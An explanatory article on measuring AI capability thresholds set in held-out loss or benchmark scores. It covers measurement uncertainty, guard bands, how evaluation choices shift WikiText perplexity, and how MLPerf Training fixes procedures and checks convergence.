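# Measuring capability thresholds defined by held-out loss or benchmark scores

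## What it means to define a capability threshold by a measurement

A capability threshold is a line, fixed in advance, between AI models that can do a particular thing and models that cannot yet do it. Companies, regulators and researchers attach consequences to crossing it. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses "threshold" for a predefined point above which further safeguards become necessary, and notes that practitioners disagree on whether a *capability* threshold includes the safeguards or only the ability. A measurement can establish only whether a model has the ability. Some capability thresholds are described in words, such as "can carry out a cyberattack without human help", while others are measurable numbers.

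Programmers who compete to train small language models quickly use a threshold of 3.28 loss on a fixed body of web text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so a model crosses the threshold when its loss falls to 3.28 or lower. Suppose that one laboratory trains a model and reports 3.27, and another follows the same published recipe and gets 3.29. The results could both be correct, because the laboratories may have tested on different parts of the text, let the model see more or less of what came before each word, or started training from different random numbers. Whether they agree that the threshold has been crossed therefore depends on details of testing and training that the number 3.28 doesn't specify.

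Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, would avoid much of this trouble. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that a developer can estimate it with little effort before training begins, and that an outsider, such as the firm that supplies the computers, can check it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, roughly what a thousand NVIDIA A100 processors would perform in a year at their rated speed. But compute measures only the resources used to train a model. Better algorithms keep lowering the number of operations that a given ability requires, and improvements made after the main training run can raise performance by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute would. A threshold set in loss or test scores stays at the same level of performance when methods improve.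 Heim and Koessler accept that capabilities track risk better than compute does, but find them much harder to measure. They would therefore use compute as a first filter, followed by capability tests. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed were divided on the role of compute.

### Loss, perplexity, bits per byte and benchmark score

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words; the component that cuts the text up is the tokenizer. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To measure *held-out loss*, an evaluator takes a text that the developers kept out of training, runs the model through it, and notes at each position the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, a quantity known as cross-entropy:

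L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over i = 1, …, N

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and xᵢ is the token at position i. A lower loss is better, and the unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. A token the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, a token given probability 1/2 adds 0.69 nats, and a token given probability 1/100 adds 4.61 nats.

*Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss, exp(L). A loss of 3.28 nats per token is a perplexity of about 26.6, meaning that the model's average uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to a choice among 26.6 equally likely tokens. Either figure can be computed from the other, and lowering the loss by 0.01 lowers the perplexity by about 1%.

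Both are averages per token, and so depend on how the tokenizer cuts the text. *Bits per byte* removes that dependence from the unit. The evaluator adds up the loss over the whole text, converts it from nats to bits, and divides by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for everybody:

bits per byte = (N × L) / (B × ln 2)

B is the number of bytes. If a tokenizer splits a text of 4.5 million bytes into one million tokens, a loss of 3.28 nats per token comes to about 1.05 bits per byte.

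A *benchmark score* is the share of a fixed set of n tasks that a model gets right. The evaluator uses a program (the harness) to give the model each task, then applies a scoring rule to each answer. Some benchmarks average several such shares, and the result depends on how they are weighted. A model that gets 80 of 100 history questions and 10 of 20 physics questions right has 75% of all the questions right, but the average of its two subject scores is 65%. A threshold of "an average of 70%" doesn't determine whether this model has crossed it unless the weighting is also specified.

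### The stated quantity and its realisation

Metrologists, who study measurement, have had to deal with gaps like this for every unit in use, and they share a vocabulary for the parts of the problem. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (JCGM, 2012) comes from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, a body of eight international organisations. It distinguishes the *measurand*, the quantity one intends to measure, from the *measurement procedure*, a description usually detailed enough for an operator to carry out the measurement. The phrase "3.28 on this text" identifies a measurand but does not yet describe a procedure for measuring it.

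To get from a definition to something one can measure against is to *realise* the definition. JCGM's entry *measurement standard* describes several ways of doing it. Physicists can build a unit directly from its definition. They can rely on a phenomenon that is highly reproducible, as they do with stabilised lasers for the metre and the Josephson effect for the volt. Or they can adopt an object as the standard, which is how the kilogram worked when the entry was written. (Since the 2019 revision of the SI, fundamental constants define all its units, as ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), the draft of a fourth edition, records.)

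A benchmark serves as a standard because people have agreed to use it, as they once agreed to use a metal cylinder to define the kilogram. No law of nature fixes how much ability it takes to answer half of its questions. Unlike the cylinder, a file of questions can be copied exactly, but two laboratories with identical files can still use different software, settings, numbers of runs and rules for deciding whether a model has reached the threshold.

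A measurement made under conditions other than the specified ones can be corrected afterwards only if the effect of the difference is known. JCGM gives the example of a steel rod whose length is specified at 20 °C but measured at 23 °C. An engineer can correct the measurement because steel expands with heat at a known rate. Nobody has such a rate for the settings of a language-model test. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda et al., 2026), a preprint by engineers at the software company EPAM Systems, reports that a single configuration change raised the score for sorting requests by intent by 4.6 percentage points on one deployment, lowered it by 3.4 points on another and had no effect on a third. Some of the preprint's comparisons rest on small samples or single runs, so part of that variation may be chance. But if even the sign of the effect varies with the model, no general correction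 exists, and the rule must specify the setting.

JCGM uses the term *definitional uncertainty* for the part of a measurement's uncertainty that comes from the limited detail in the quantity's definition, and treats it as the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that quantity. A threshold of "50% on this test" that doesn't specify the prompt or what counts as a right answer is compatible with a set of true values. Specifying the rule in more detail would shrink that set, but adding questions or measuring more carefully would not.

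The vocabulary also separates two kinds of agreement between measurements. JCGM's entry *repeatability condition of measurement* defines *repeatability* conditions as those in which the same operators measure the same or similar objects by the same procedure, on the same system and in the same place, over a short time. Under *reproducibility* conditions, according to JCGM, the places, operators and measuring systems differ, and the systems may use different procedures; a specification should therefore list, as far as practical, what changed and what did not. IUPAC's *measurement reproducibility*, an entry in the glossary of the international chemists' union, gives "between-laboratory precision" as a synonym, and a threshold for two laboratories needs this kind of agreement. A developer who runs its own test ten times and gets nearly the same score each time has shown repeatability, but not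 whether a regulator using other software would get a similar score.

Even repeatability takes some effort. Grynets and colleagues used a language model to judge whether migrated database code kept its original meaning. They ran it at temperature 0, which is meant to remove chance by making the model always choose its most probable output. The judge still changed its verdict on 16.2% of the items they gave it again.

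### Where the variation comes in

Two laboratories that apply the same threshold can part ways at any of these points:

- Training run: the same recipe with another seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, ends in a slightly different model.
- Architecture: networks of different design reach different losses from the same data and the same compute.
- Training data: text that resembles the evaluation text lowers the loss, and leaked test questions raise the score without any gain in ability.
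- Evaluation set: another sample of text, or a corrected edition of the same questions, gives another value.
- Harness and settings: the wording of the prompt, the number of worked examples in it and the length of text that the model may see all affect the result.
- Scoring rule: a strict rule rejects answers that a lenient one accepts.

Which sources of variation count as measurement error depends on whether the threshold applies to a model or to a training recipe. A company policy or a law usually concerns one finished model. Its seed, design and training data are then fixed facts about the model, and two honest evaluators can disagree only because of the evaluation set, the harness or the scoring rule. Leaked test questions are an exception, because evaluators can agree on the score even though it no longer reliably reflects the model's capability. A research claim that a recipe reaches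 a held-out loss of 3.28 concerns the recipe. A single run below 3.28 is weak evidence for that claim, since the next seed may land above it, so the claimant has to train several models and report how much their losses vary.

The scoring rule can change where a model falls relative to a threshold. Grynets and colleagues checked 216 units of migrated database code against a real Oracle database and found 108, or 50%, demonstrably correct. They also warn that a system's self-reported success can exceed what an independent check finds. If the threshold were 50%, a laboratory that relied on the system's own report could place the model well above it, while a second laboratory that ran the code would place the same model exactly on it.

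### The standard error of a score

Suppose now that everybody agrees on the procedure, down to the last setting. A test with a limited number of questions still leaves a margin of chance, and for a benchmark score the margin is easy to calculate. Each answer counts as 1 or 0. If the model's true success rate on questions of this kind is p, a single answer has variance p(1 − p), the average of n independent answers has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error is the square root of that:

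SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

On a 200-question test with a threshold of 50%, the standard error at the threshold is √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. Showing with one-sided 95% confidence that a model is above or below the threshold requires a score at least 1.645 standard errors, or 5.8 points, away from it. A model that scores 53% (106 right answers) has therefore not been shown to be above the threshold, because a model whose true rate was exactly 50% would do as well or better in roughly one test out of five. A model must score about 56% to be shown to be above the threshold and less than about 44% to be shown to be below it, and scores in between leave the question undecided.

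The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so a test needs about 750 questions to distinguish a score of 53% from 50%. Even then, a model whose true rate is 53% would score below 53% in half of all tests. An evaluator who wants to detect the difference in four out of five tests needs about 1,700 questions.

The formula assumes that the questions are drawn at random from a large pool and that success on one is independent of success on the next. Questions that come in groups, such as ten about one passage, provide less information than the same number of independent questions. The random-draw assumption fits only one of two readings of the threshold, and a rule that states a percentage and names a test usually doesn't specify which is meant. If the measurand is the model's success rate on questions *of this kind*, variation from the choice of questions counts as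 error. If it is the score on *these* 200 questions, there was no draw, and two laboratories that use the same file can disagree only because of randomness in the model's answers or differences in harness and scoring.

Held-out loss has much less sampling error than a benchmark score, because it is averaged over so many tokens. If the losses on single tokens had a standard deviation of 3 nats, for example, the mean over ten million independent tokens would have a standard error of about 0.001 nats. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so the real error is larger, but it can still be small compared with the effect of changing the text or settings.

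### Guard bands and the burden of proof

A score of 47% or 53% on the 200-question test falls in the undecided zone, but someone still has to act on it. Manufacturers and inspectors face the same problem. JCGM's (2012) guide to deciding whether an item meets a requirement distinguishes the limit on the true value from the *acceptance limit*, which is the limit on the measured value that the inspector uses to accept or reject the item. The gap between the two limits is called a *guard band*. It reduces either the consumer's risk (that a bad item passes) or the producer's risk (that a good item fails) while increasing the other.

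For an AI model the "bad item" is a model above the threshold that escapes the safeguards. If the developer must prove that its model is below 50%, the acceptance limit moves down to about 44%. If the regulator must prove that the model is above 50%, the limit moves up to about 56%. With no guard band the line itself decides, and a model close to it gets a verdict little better than a coin toss. The same four scores then lead to different treatment:

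| Score on 200 questions | No guard band | Developer must prove "below" | Regulator must prove "above" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | below | below | below |
| 47% | below | above | below |
| 53% | above | above | below |
| 57% | above | above | above |

Allowing for measurement uncertainty can shift a threshold considerably. LabRulez's *Use of uncertainty in compliance*, a summary of practice for chemical laboratories, gives the example of a contaminant with an upper limit of 2 nanograms per gram, where a breach is declared only if it is at least 95% probable. The acceptance limit is then 3.6, so a sample measured at 3.3 passes, although the reading is 65% over the upper limit. Under a different assumption about the shape of the errors, the acceptance limit falls to about 3.2 and the same sample fails.

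The burden of proof also changes what a developer gains from careful measurement. If a regulator must prove that a model is over the threshold, the model has to score nearly 62% on a 50-question test, but less than 53% is enough on a 1,000-question test. The developer therefore benefits from a short, noisy test. If the developer must prove that the model is below the threshold, it benefits from a longer test, because the model would have to score below about 38% with 50 questions but only below about 47% with 1,000. The 166 experts in the survey by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that companies may underestimate risks, on purpose or not, to stay below a threshold. That is a reason to put the burden on developers, though doing so disadvantages those whose models are below the threshold but who cannot quite prove it. Balancing that disadvantage against the danger requires a judgment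 beyond statistics, and JCGM treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of being wrong.

The same arithmetic applies to a loss, with the direction reversed. Proving that a training recipe reaches a loss of 3.28 requires showing that its average loss over several runs is below 3.28 by a margin that depends on how much the runs vary.

JCGM attaches a condition to all these calculations: the quantity must be defined in enough detail to have an essentially unique true value. The six-point guard band in the example accounts only for random variation in which 200 questions were drawn. A second laboratory using a different prompt format could shift the score by several more points. No formula predicts this shift, so someone has to measure it by changing the text, code and settings and comparing the scores.

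## WikiText perplexity: how evaluation choices change a measured loss

WikiText-103 is a collection of English Wikipedia articles, published in 2016, that researchers used for years to compare language models. Its training set has about 100 million tokens and its test set has 245,566, and papers usually report the result as a perplexity. It is still in use. *Byte Language Models* (2026) reuses the held-out text from the training of OLMo 3, an open model, and that text includes WikiText-103 alongside books, code, web pages and scientific papers.

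Researchers who report a WikiText perplexity all test on the same file, but they have differed in how they count tokens, how they clean the text and how much earlier text their models can use. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses results from more than 200 models, on WikiText and the older Penn Treebank, to estimate how fast training methods improve. Its appendix lists these differences in evaluation, and several have effects as large as the yearly improvement the paper set out to measure.

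### The same loss divided by different counts

Suppose model A's tokenizer splits a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens, which A predicts at an average loss of 2.80 nats per token, while model B's tokenizer splits it into 200 tokens, which B predicts at an average of 3.40 nats. A's total loss is 700 nats, or 1.01 bits per byte, and B's is 680 nats, or 0.98 bits per byte. B is the better predictor because it gives the whole text a probability nearly 500 million times as high (e²⁰). B would pass a threshold of 1.00 bits per byte and A would fail it, but the results are reversed at a threshold of 3.0 nats per token, because B's tokens are longer and each one is harder to predict.

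Even with a single tokenizer, the meaning of a loss per token depends on the text. *The Languini Kitchen* (Stanić, Ashley and colleagues, 2023) applied one tokenizer, built from WikiText, to several groups of books. A token covered 3.67 bytes on average in books about woodworking but only 2.52 in books for learning French. A loss of 3.0 nats per token would be 1.18 bits per byte on the woodworking books and 1.72 on the French ones.

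WikiText has its own version of the problem. The file comes already cut into words and punctuation marks, and early models predicted these one at a time. Later models use sub-word tokens, which are often pieces of words, so they need more tokens for the same text. When Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, tested models they had trained at NVIDIA, their tokenizer turned the 245,566 original tokens of the test text into 270,329. Dividing by the larger number would have lowered the perplexity without any better prediction. They therefore added up the loss over all 270,329 sub-word tokens and divided by the original count:

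perplexity = exp(total loss / 245,566)

Their largest model, with 8.3 billion parameters, got a perplexity of 10.81 this way, against a previous best of 15.79. Dividing by their own token count would have given about 8.7 for the same predictions, lowering the loss by 0.22 nats, from 2.38 to 2.16. Their 2.5-billion-parameter model scored 12.76, only 0.17 nats worse than the large one, so the choice of denominator changed the loss by more than the threefold difference in model size did.

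In *Block-Recurrent Transformers*, Hutchins, Schlag and colleagues (2022) made the same conversion for PG19, a collection of books from before 1919. Its test set has 6,966,499 words, which their tokenizer splits into 10,523,460 tokens. They also saw the case of models A and B in practice. When they replaced a ready-made vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens with one of the same size built from the books, the loss per token rose, but the perplexity per word improved slightly because the text now needed fewer tokens.

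Still, Hutchins and colleagues argue that published perplexities of different models, converted or not, cannot be meaningfully compared unless all other variables are strictly controlled. Vocabularies of equal size differ in quality, and the learning-rate schedule, batch size, number of training steps and optimizer all make a large difference to the final figure. A converted perplexity can show that one finished model predicts a text better than another, but it can't show that the better model's architecture is the reason. The warning therefore applies fully to a claim that a design or recipe reaches a given loss, but much less to a rule about one finished model.

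### What bits per byte leaves open

*Objective vs. Search* (2026), a study of tokenizers, treats bits per byte as directly comparable across tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, call the belief that the measure is neutral between tokenizers a myth, and they have a neat test for it. Imagine models that have learned nothing and give every token in their vocabulary the same probability. If the measure were neutral, they would all get the same value. With V tokens in the vocabulary, each token costs log₂ V bits, so

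bits per byte = (tokens per byte) × log₂ V

A larger vocabulary needs fewer tokens for a text but makes each one more expensive, and the two changes do not cancel. On English web text Schaeffer and Koyejo find the lowest value at a vocabulary of about 24,000. Figures that Stanić and colleagues published for English books three years earlier give the same pattern when put into the formula:

| Vocabulary | Bytes per token | Bits per token, untrained | Bits per byte, untrained |
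|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 2.84 | 11 | 3.87 |
| 8,192 | 3.54 | 13 | 3.67 |
| 32,768 | 4.02 | 15 | 3.73 |
| 131,072 | 4.25 | 17 | 4.00 |

The gap between the second row and the last is 0.33 bits per byte, ten times the gap between models A and B, and none of it reflects learning. The untrained models can't show how much of this head start survives training. The vocabulary size that gives the lowest value also varies by language. Schaeffer and Koyejo found it at 504 tokens for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian, and for Chinese they found no lowest point up to a vocabulary of about a million.

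Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no measure can have all three of these properties: only the true distribution gets the best score, identical predictions get identical scores, and untrained models get the same score whatever their tokenizer. Bits per byte has the first two but lacks the third, which seems the right one to give up for a threshold. A threshold applies to a finished model, whose network and tokenizer are always run together, so what matters is how well the pair predicts the text. Lacking the third property is a problem when researchers want to separate the network's contribution from the tokenizer's, and Stanić and colleagues concede that their own byte-based measure does not resolve this.

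A subtler flaw arises because a tokenizer could split the same sentence in several ways. "Unhappy" might be one token, or "un" and "happy". The model spreads its probability over all the possible splits, but the evaluator counts only the one the tokenizer produces. *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022) notes that adding up all of them is not feasible. The measured loss is therefore somewhat higher than the true loss on the text, possibly by different amounts for different tokenizers.

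The size of a percentage change in perplexity also depends on whether perplexity is measured per token or per byte. *zip2zip* (2025), which tests a method that changes the tokenizer while the model is running, reports byte-level perplexity, the exponential of the total loss divided by the number of bytes. If tokens average 4.5 bytes, a 10% fall in perplexity per token is a 2.3% fall in perplexity per byte. A tolerance of "within 5% of the reference model" is therefore stricter per token than per byte.

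### How much earlier text the model may use

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, can process only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. The WikiText test is much longer than most windows, so the evaluator has to split it. Cutting it into window-length pieces and testing each one separately takes the least compute. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a 4,500-token document and a 2,048-token window, which makes two full pieces and a remainder of 404 tokens. At the start of each piece, the model predicts badly because it has almost no earlier text to predict from. On average, it has only half a window of earlier text.

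Splitting documents into separate window-length pieces favours models with long windows, because they predict fewer tokens with little preceding text. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced a large training dataset, compared GPT-2 and GPT-3 on that dataset's test set, using pieces of 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 2,048 for GPT-3. Its plot of loss against position in the piece shows lower loss on later tokens than on early ones.

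The alternative is a sliding window, which the evaluator moves forward by a fixed number of tokens, the stride, scoring only the new tokens each time. Shoeybi and colleagues used a window of 1,024 tokens and a stride of 32, so every token scored after the first window had at least 992 tokens before it. Covering the test text this way takes about 8,400 forward passes, compared with 264 if the text is split into separate pieces. As models grew, evaluators chose larger strides to save computing time. Ho and colleagues estimate that this raises perplexity by about 10% for realistic settings.

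Models evaluated with the same stride can still have different amounts of context. *Cedille* (2022), a report on a French language model, used a stride of 512 tokens to compare several models on a French counterpart of WikiText. Models with a window of 1,024 tokens had 512 tokens of earlier text for each prediction, while those with a window of 2,048 had 1,536. The models with longer windows generally did better, but the comparison can't separate their skill from the effect of the extra text. A threshold would need to state the minimum context as well as the stride.

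There is also no standard correction for a longer context. Hutchins and colleagues trained the same basic network with windows of 512 and 2,048 tokens. Based on the losses they report, perplexity with the longer window was about 3% lower on old books, 9% lower on mathematics papers and 13% lower on computer code. Their explanation is that technical text contains definitions, theorems and citations that the model can look up directly if they are still in the window.

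Evaluators also differ in how they handle document boundaries. *The Pile* processed each document separately. *Any-Precision LLM* (2024), a paper on compressing models, joined the WikiText test articles into one long string before cutting it into segments, so the start of an article may follow the end of an unrelated one.

### Changing the text, or the model, during the test

Splitting WikiText into words left traces in the file, such as spaces where ordinary writing has none. A model trained on normal web pages assigns these low probability. The developers of GPT-2 reversed the splitting before testing, which improved perplexity by about 10% according to Ho and colleagues. Shoeybi and colleagues did the same, using an invertible clean-up, meaning that the original could be recovered from the cleaned text. Otherwise, an evaluator could improve the score by deleting whatever is hard to predict.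 They also divided the total loss by the number of tokens in the text before cleaning.

Penn Treebank has the marker "<unk>" in place of rare words. Many tokenizers treat this string as a special symbol that the model hardly ever has to predict, which sharply raises perplexity. *Any-Precision LLM* avoids this by splitting each marker into its five characters. The split probably lowers the average loss per token, since the last few characters are nearly certain once the first ones have appeared, and each adds a low-loss token to the count.

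Some researchers also let the model adapt during the test, by updating its weights after each passage or by letting it consult a store of recent text. A rare name that adds many nats to the loss in an article's first paragraph then adds few in the second. This is legitimate because the model still predicts each token before it has access to that token, and it sometimes lowers the loss as much as cleaning the text does. But the model changes during the test, so whoever writes a rule has to specify whether that is allowed. Ho and colleagues excluded models with such stores or with retrieval from their analysis.

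We can use these figures to estimate the range of results a single model could get. The table shows this range for Shoeybi and colleagues' largest model when only the evaluation changes. The second row is exact arithmetic. The last three rows are rough because they apply the 10% effects that Ho and colleagues report from other models.

| Evaluation of the 8.3-billion-parameter model | Perplexity | Loss in nats |
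|---|---|---|
| As published | 10.81 | 2.38 |
| Divided by the sub-word token count | 8.7 | 2.16 |
| Long stride | about 11.9 | 2.48 |
| Text not cleaned | about 12.0 | 2.49 |
| Long stride and text not cleaned | about 13.2 | 2.58 |

A threshold of "2.4 nats on WikiText-103" would pass this model in the first two rows and fail it in the others.

### Training text that resembles the test

The largest effect that Ho and colleagues list comes from the training data. They cite an experiment from *The Pile* with a 1.3-billion-parameter model built like GPT-3. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text, without changing the total amount of training text, lowered WikiText perplexity by about a third, from 8.27 to 5.59, which is a 0.39-nat drop in loss. The share of the drop due to Wikipedia alone is unknown because the other text was added with it.

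Training on Wikipedia text can lower a model's WikiText loss in two ways. The model may learn how Wikipedia articles are written, including their openings, dates and section headings, which helps it predict articles it has never seen. Or the training text may contain the test articles themselves, in which case the test measures memory. Shoeybi and colleagues trained partly on Wikipedia and removed the articles that appear in the WikiText test set. Copies could still have come in through their web text, so they also looked for shared eight-word sequences. At most 10.8% of the sequences in the test set also occurred in their training data. The overlap between WikiText's own training and test sets, which contain different articles, is 9.09%, so most of the overlap they found seems to come from stock phrases. They concluded that their training data contained no test documents, though a search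 for identical sequences would miss a reworded article.

Stanić and colleagues faced the same risk with books, where a second edition or an American version of a British title can put nearly all of a held-out book in the training set. Before training, they compared all the books by content and removed about 5,500 near-duplicates, more than 3% of the collection.

If a model was trained on the WikiText test articles, two laboratories can agree on its loss and both be misled, as with leaked test questions. Only someone with the training data, usually the developer, can check for this overlap. The problem is greater for WikiText than for fresh text, because the articles have been public for a decade and training data often includes Wikipedia.

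### Noise or trend

Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of better training methods lowers perplexity by about 10%. Set against that figure, the differences between evaluations look alarming:

| Change | Effect on perplexity | Years of better methods |
|---|---|---|
| From whole words to sub-word tokens | about −30% | 3.4 |
| Cleaning the text | about −10% | 1 |
| Longer stride | about +10% | 0.9 |
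| Wikipedia and other high-quality text in training | −32% (one model) | 3.7 |

The first row comes from a single experiment with a recurrent network of the kind used before GPT-2. Sub-word tokens help because the network can build rare words from familiar pieces, whereas a word-level model has to pick them from hundreds of thousands of candidates. If an evaluator doesn't convert back to the original token count, part of the drop in perplexity comes from dividing the total loss by a larger number of tokens. For Shoeybi and colleagues' smallest model, using the unconverted count would alone have lowered the perplexity by 24%, from 19.31 to 14.7.

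Ho and colleagues reply that these effects are mostly noise. An evaluation quirk distorts a trend only if newer papers differ from older ones in a consistent direction, and they think average practice changed far too little from year to year to produce a 10% annual fall. As an extreme test, suppose that every early model in their data used whole words and uncleaned text, and every late one used sub-words and cleaned text. The two effects add up to 0.46 nats, or about 4% a year from 2012 to 2023. If the whole field had switched at once halfway through, a fitted straight line would show a fall of about 6% a year. The longer strides of later evaluations would partly offset this. Even this scenario, which is far more uniform than the real literature, would explain only about half of the trend.

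The effect of training data is harder to classify because it has no clear direction over time. Early models were trained on WikiText's training set, which closely resembles the test set. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that excluded Wikipedia, so its perplexity was worse than it would otherwise have been. Many later models were again trained on data that included Wikipedia.

In one direct check, Ho and colleagues added a term for vocabulary size to their formula and re-estimated how long better methods take to halve the compute needed for a given perplexity. The estimate fell only from 8.4 to 8.0 months, although the range of uncertainty widened from 4.5–14.3 months to 4.0–17.1. This is limited evidence that vocabulary size matters little, because most models tested on the same text had nearly the same vocabulary, about 10,000 tokens for Penn Treebank and 268,000 for WikiText-103. Ho and colleagues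 expect the move to sub-words to show up as a one-time improvement around the first GPT models, which may exaggerate progress there. They also say that many papers gave too little detail for them to verify how the evaluation was done.

Context length is the only item on the list that is clearly a trend. Windows have grown year after year, and Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the resulting yearly reduction in loss was 10–60% as large as the reduction from better methods. They suggest that longer context may be part of algorithmic progress, which is fair when a new technique makes the longer window practical, but not when an evaluator gives an unchanged model more text.

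The reply is a reasonable defence of a long-run average, though it leaves room for a sizeable bias. It doesn't help anyone who sets a threshold. A random error of 10% on each of the 231 models in the analysis shrinks to less than 1% in their average, but a threshold applies to one model, where the error keeps its full size. Random variation in training has a much smaller effect. When Hutchins and colleagues trained models on PG19 three times each, with different seeds and the training text in a different order, the results differed by at most 0.007 bits per token, or half a percent of perplexity. Changing the stride or using an uncleaned file can shift the result by twenty times as much.

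## MLPerf Training: an industry procedure for reaching a fixed loss

WikiText results would disagree much less if everybody trained the same model and tested it with the same tokenizer, text and code. MLPerf Training comes close to this. It is a series of contests in which chip makers, server makers and cloud companies train a prescribed model to a prescribed quality, and the result is the time they needed. MLCommons, an engineering consortium with over 125 members and affiliates, runs the contests, and MLCommons (2025) counted 201 results from 20 organisations in the June 2025 round. The companies use their results to sell hardware, so each has a reason to look for shortcuts to the target and to check that its rivals haven't taken any.

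### Why the clock stops at a quality target

Some changes let a computer process more training examples per second but make the model learn less from each one, as *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) explains. Processing speed is therefore an unreliable measure of training speed, though it is easier to measure. With about 4,000 images in each batch (the group of examples processed between two updates of the model's weights), the image classifier ResNet-50 needed about 64 passes through the training data to reach 74.9% accuracy. With about 16,000 images per batch, it could need more than 80 passes, or 30% more computation. Larger batches keep more processors busy, so they can increase the number of examples processed per second even when the model learns more slowly. Low-precision arithmetic is also faster, but it can reduce accuracy in ways that may appear only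 after tens of passes, which a short speed test would miss.

MLPerf measures the time from when the system first accesses the data to when the model reaches a target on held-out data. The original rules excluded the time spent starting the machines and converting the data files, as well as up to 20 minutes of model setup. In the talk *Challenges and Directions in ML System Performance*, MLCommons' executive director, Kanter (2021), called time to train the "least bad choice", noting that it is expensive to measure and varies a lot between runs.

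### Choosing a target that every run can reach

MLCommons publishes a reference implementation for each benchmark, a working program that defines the model and how to train it. Mattson and colleagues chose the targets by running these programs repeatedly. They set the targets high, although low ones would have saved the contestants money, because a shortcut that harms the finished model may do no visible harm early in training, and because runs differ most from one another at that stage. In five runs of ResNet-50 with different seeds, accuracy fluctuated considerably more during the first 30 passes than later. Some runs would never reach a target equal to the best published result, so Mattson and colleagues set several targets slightly below it. In the second round, six months after the first, the ResNet-50 target rose from 74.9% to 75.9%.

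The slope of the learning curve matters as well. Suppose that loss is falling by s nats per training step when it nears the target, and that one run's loss is δ nats higher than another's. The worse run then reaches the target later by about

Δt = δ / s

steps. As training goes on, δ tends to shrink, but so does s, because the curve flattens. A target on the flat part can make the finishing times differ widely even when the models are nearly identical. The most stable target lies after the early fluctuations and before the curve levels off, and only repeated runs can show where that is.

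Requiring a particular seed wouldn't remove the variation between runs. Mattson and colleagues saw considerable differences in MiniGo, a program that learns to play Go, even with the same seed. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order can change with the hardware and software.

### What the closed division fixes

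Companies that want a direct comparison enter the *closed division*. They may rewrite the reference program for their own machines, but the model, its initial weights, the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights) and the processing and order of the data must stay mathematically equivalent. Kanter's slides give batch size, number format and padding as examples of what companies may change, and the number of layers and the random ordering of the data as examples of what they may not. Companies have an especially wide choice of number format. Dell Technologies' *MLPerf Training introduction*, a white paper on the 2023 benchmarks, lists ten approved formats, from 64-bit numbers down to 4-bit integers. Allowing this choice is fairly safe because a format that damages learning makes the model reach the target late or never.

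Equivalence takes more specifying than one might expect. Mattson and colleagues counted at least five variants of ResNet-50 in circulation, and found that popular training programs implement the same optimizer in two ways. In both, the program keeps a running total v of past gradients g (the directions in which the weights should move), shrinks it by a factor α at each step, and uses a learning rate η to set the size of the update:

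- Caffe: v ← αv + ηg, then w ← w − v
- PyTorch and TensorFlow: v ← αv + g, then w ← w − ηv

The two give the same weights w as long as η stays constant. Most recipes change η during training, which makes the results diverge, usually by very little but sometimes enough to hinder learning with large batches.

Contestants may tune a short list of settings, because a machine with thousands of processors needs larger batches than a machine with eight, and larger batches need different learning rates. MLPerf limits the search so that a company can't win just by paying for more trials. In the early rounds, a contestant could borrow a rival's settings after everyone had submitted, and then resubmit. For the language model Llama 3.1 405B, MLCommons forbade both searching and borrowing because the runs are expensive. Most settings for this benchmark are fixed, and formulas based on the batch size determine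 the rest.

### Repeated runs and reference convergence points

MLPerf requires each company to submit several runs because a single lucky run could otherwise win. Mattson and colleagues chose five runs for image tasks and ten for the others after studying how much the reference programs varied. MLPerf drops the fastest and slowest runs and averages the rest. In its white paper, Dell Technologies lists 2023 benchmarks that require anywhere from three runs, for the large language model, to 40, for segmenting medical images. It attributes such differences to the variance of the results, the cost of a run and the likelihood that a run reaches the target.

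Dropping the best and worst of three runs leaves only the middle one. If run results are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, this median has a standard error of about 0.67σ, compared with about 0.32σ for the average of the middle eight of ten runs. A three-run benchmark therefore needs runs that vary about half as much to be equally reliable.

Each MLPerf run stops at the first evaluation that meets the target loss. A run has many chances to do so, and a temporary dip in the loss counts as success. The NanoGPT speedrun (the contest behind the 3.28 threshold) instead uses a significance test to check whether the average loss of the runs is below its target. MLPerf's rule is fair to contestants, since they all face it, but it makes "reached 3.3" a weaker claim than "has an average loss of 3.3".

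By 2021 MLCommons had added a check on how fast the models learn. For a given batch size and settings, it records how much training the reference program needs to reach the target over many runs, and calls these records *reference convergence points*. A company whose model reaches the target with noticeably less training has probably changed something that the rules hold fixed, or had unusual luck. Either way, its time reflects more than the speed of its machines.

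For example, the 20 reference runs for Llama 3.1 8B at a batch size of 32 needed between 196,608 and 233,472 training sequences, each about 8,200 tokens long, to reach the target loss. The mean was 215,040 and the standard deviation was 11,977, or 5.6%. From these figures the checking program derived a minimum of 206,333, 4% below the mean, and it rejected a set of runs that averaged 180,576. Three of the 20 reference runs also fell below the minimum, so the check would be unfair if applied to single runs, but the average of ten legitimate runs would fall below it only about 3% of the time.

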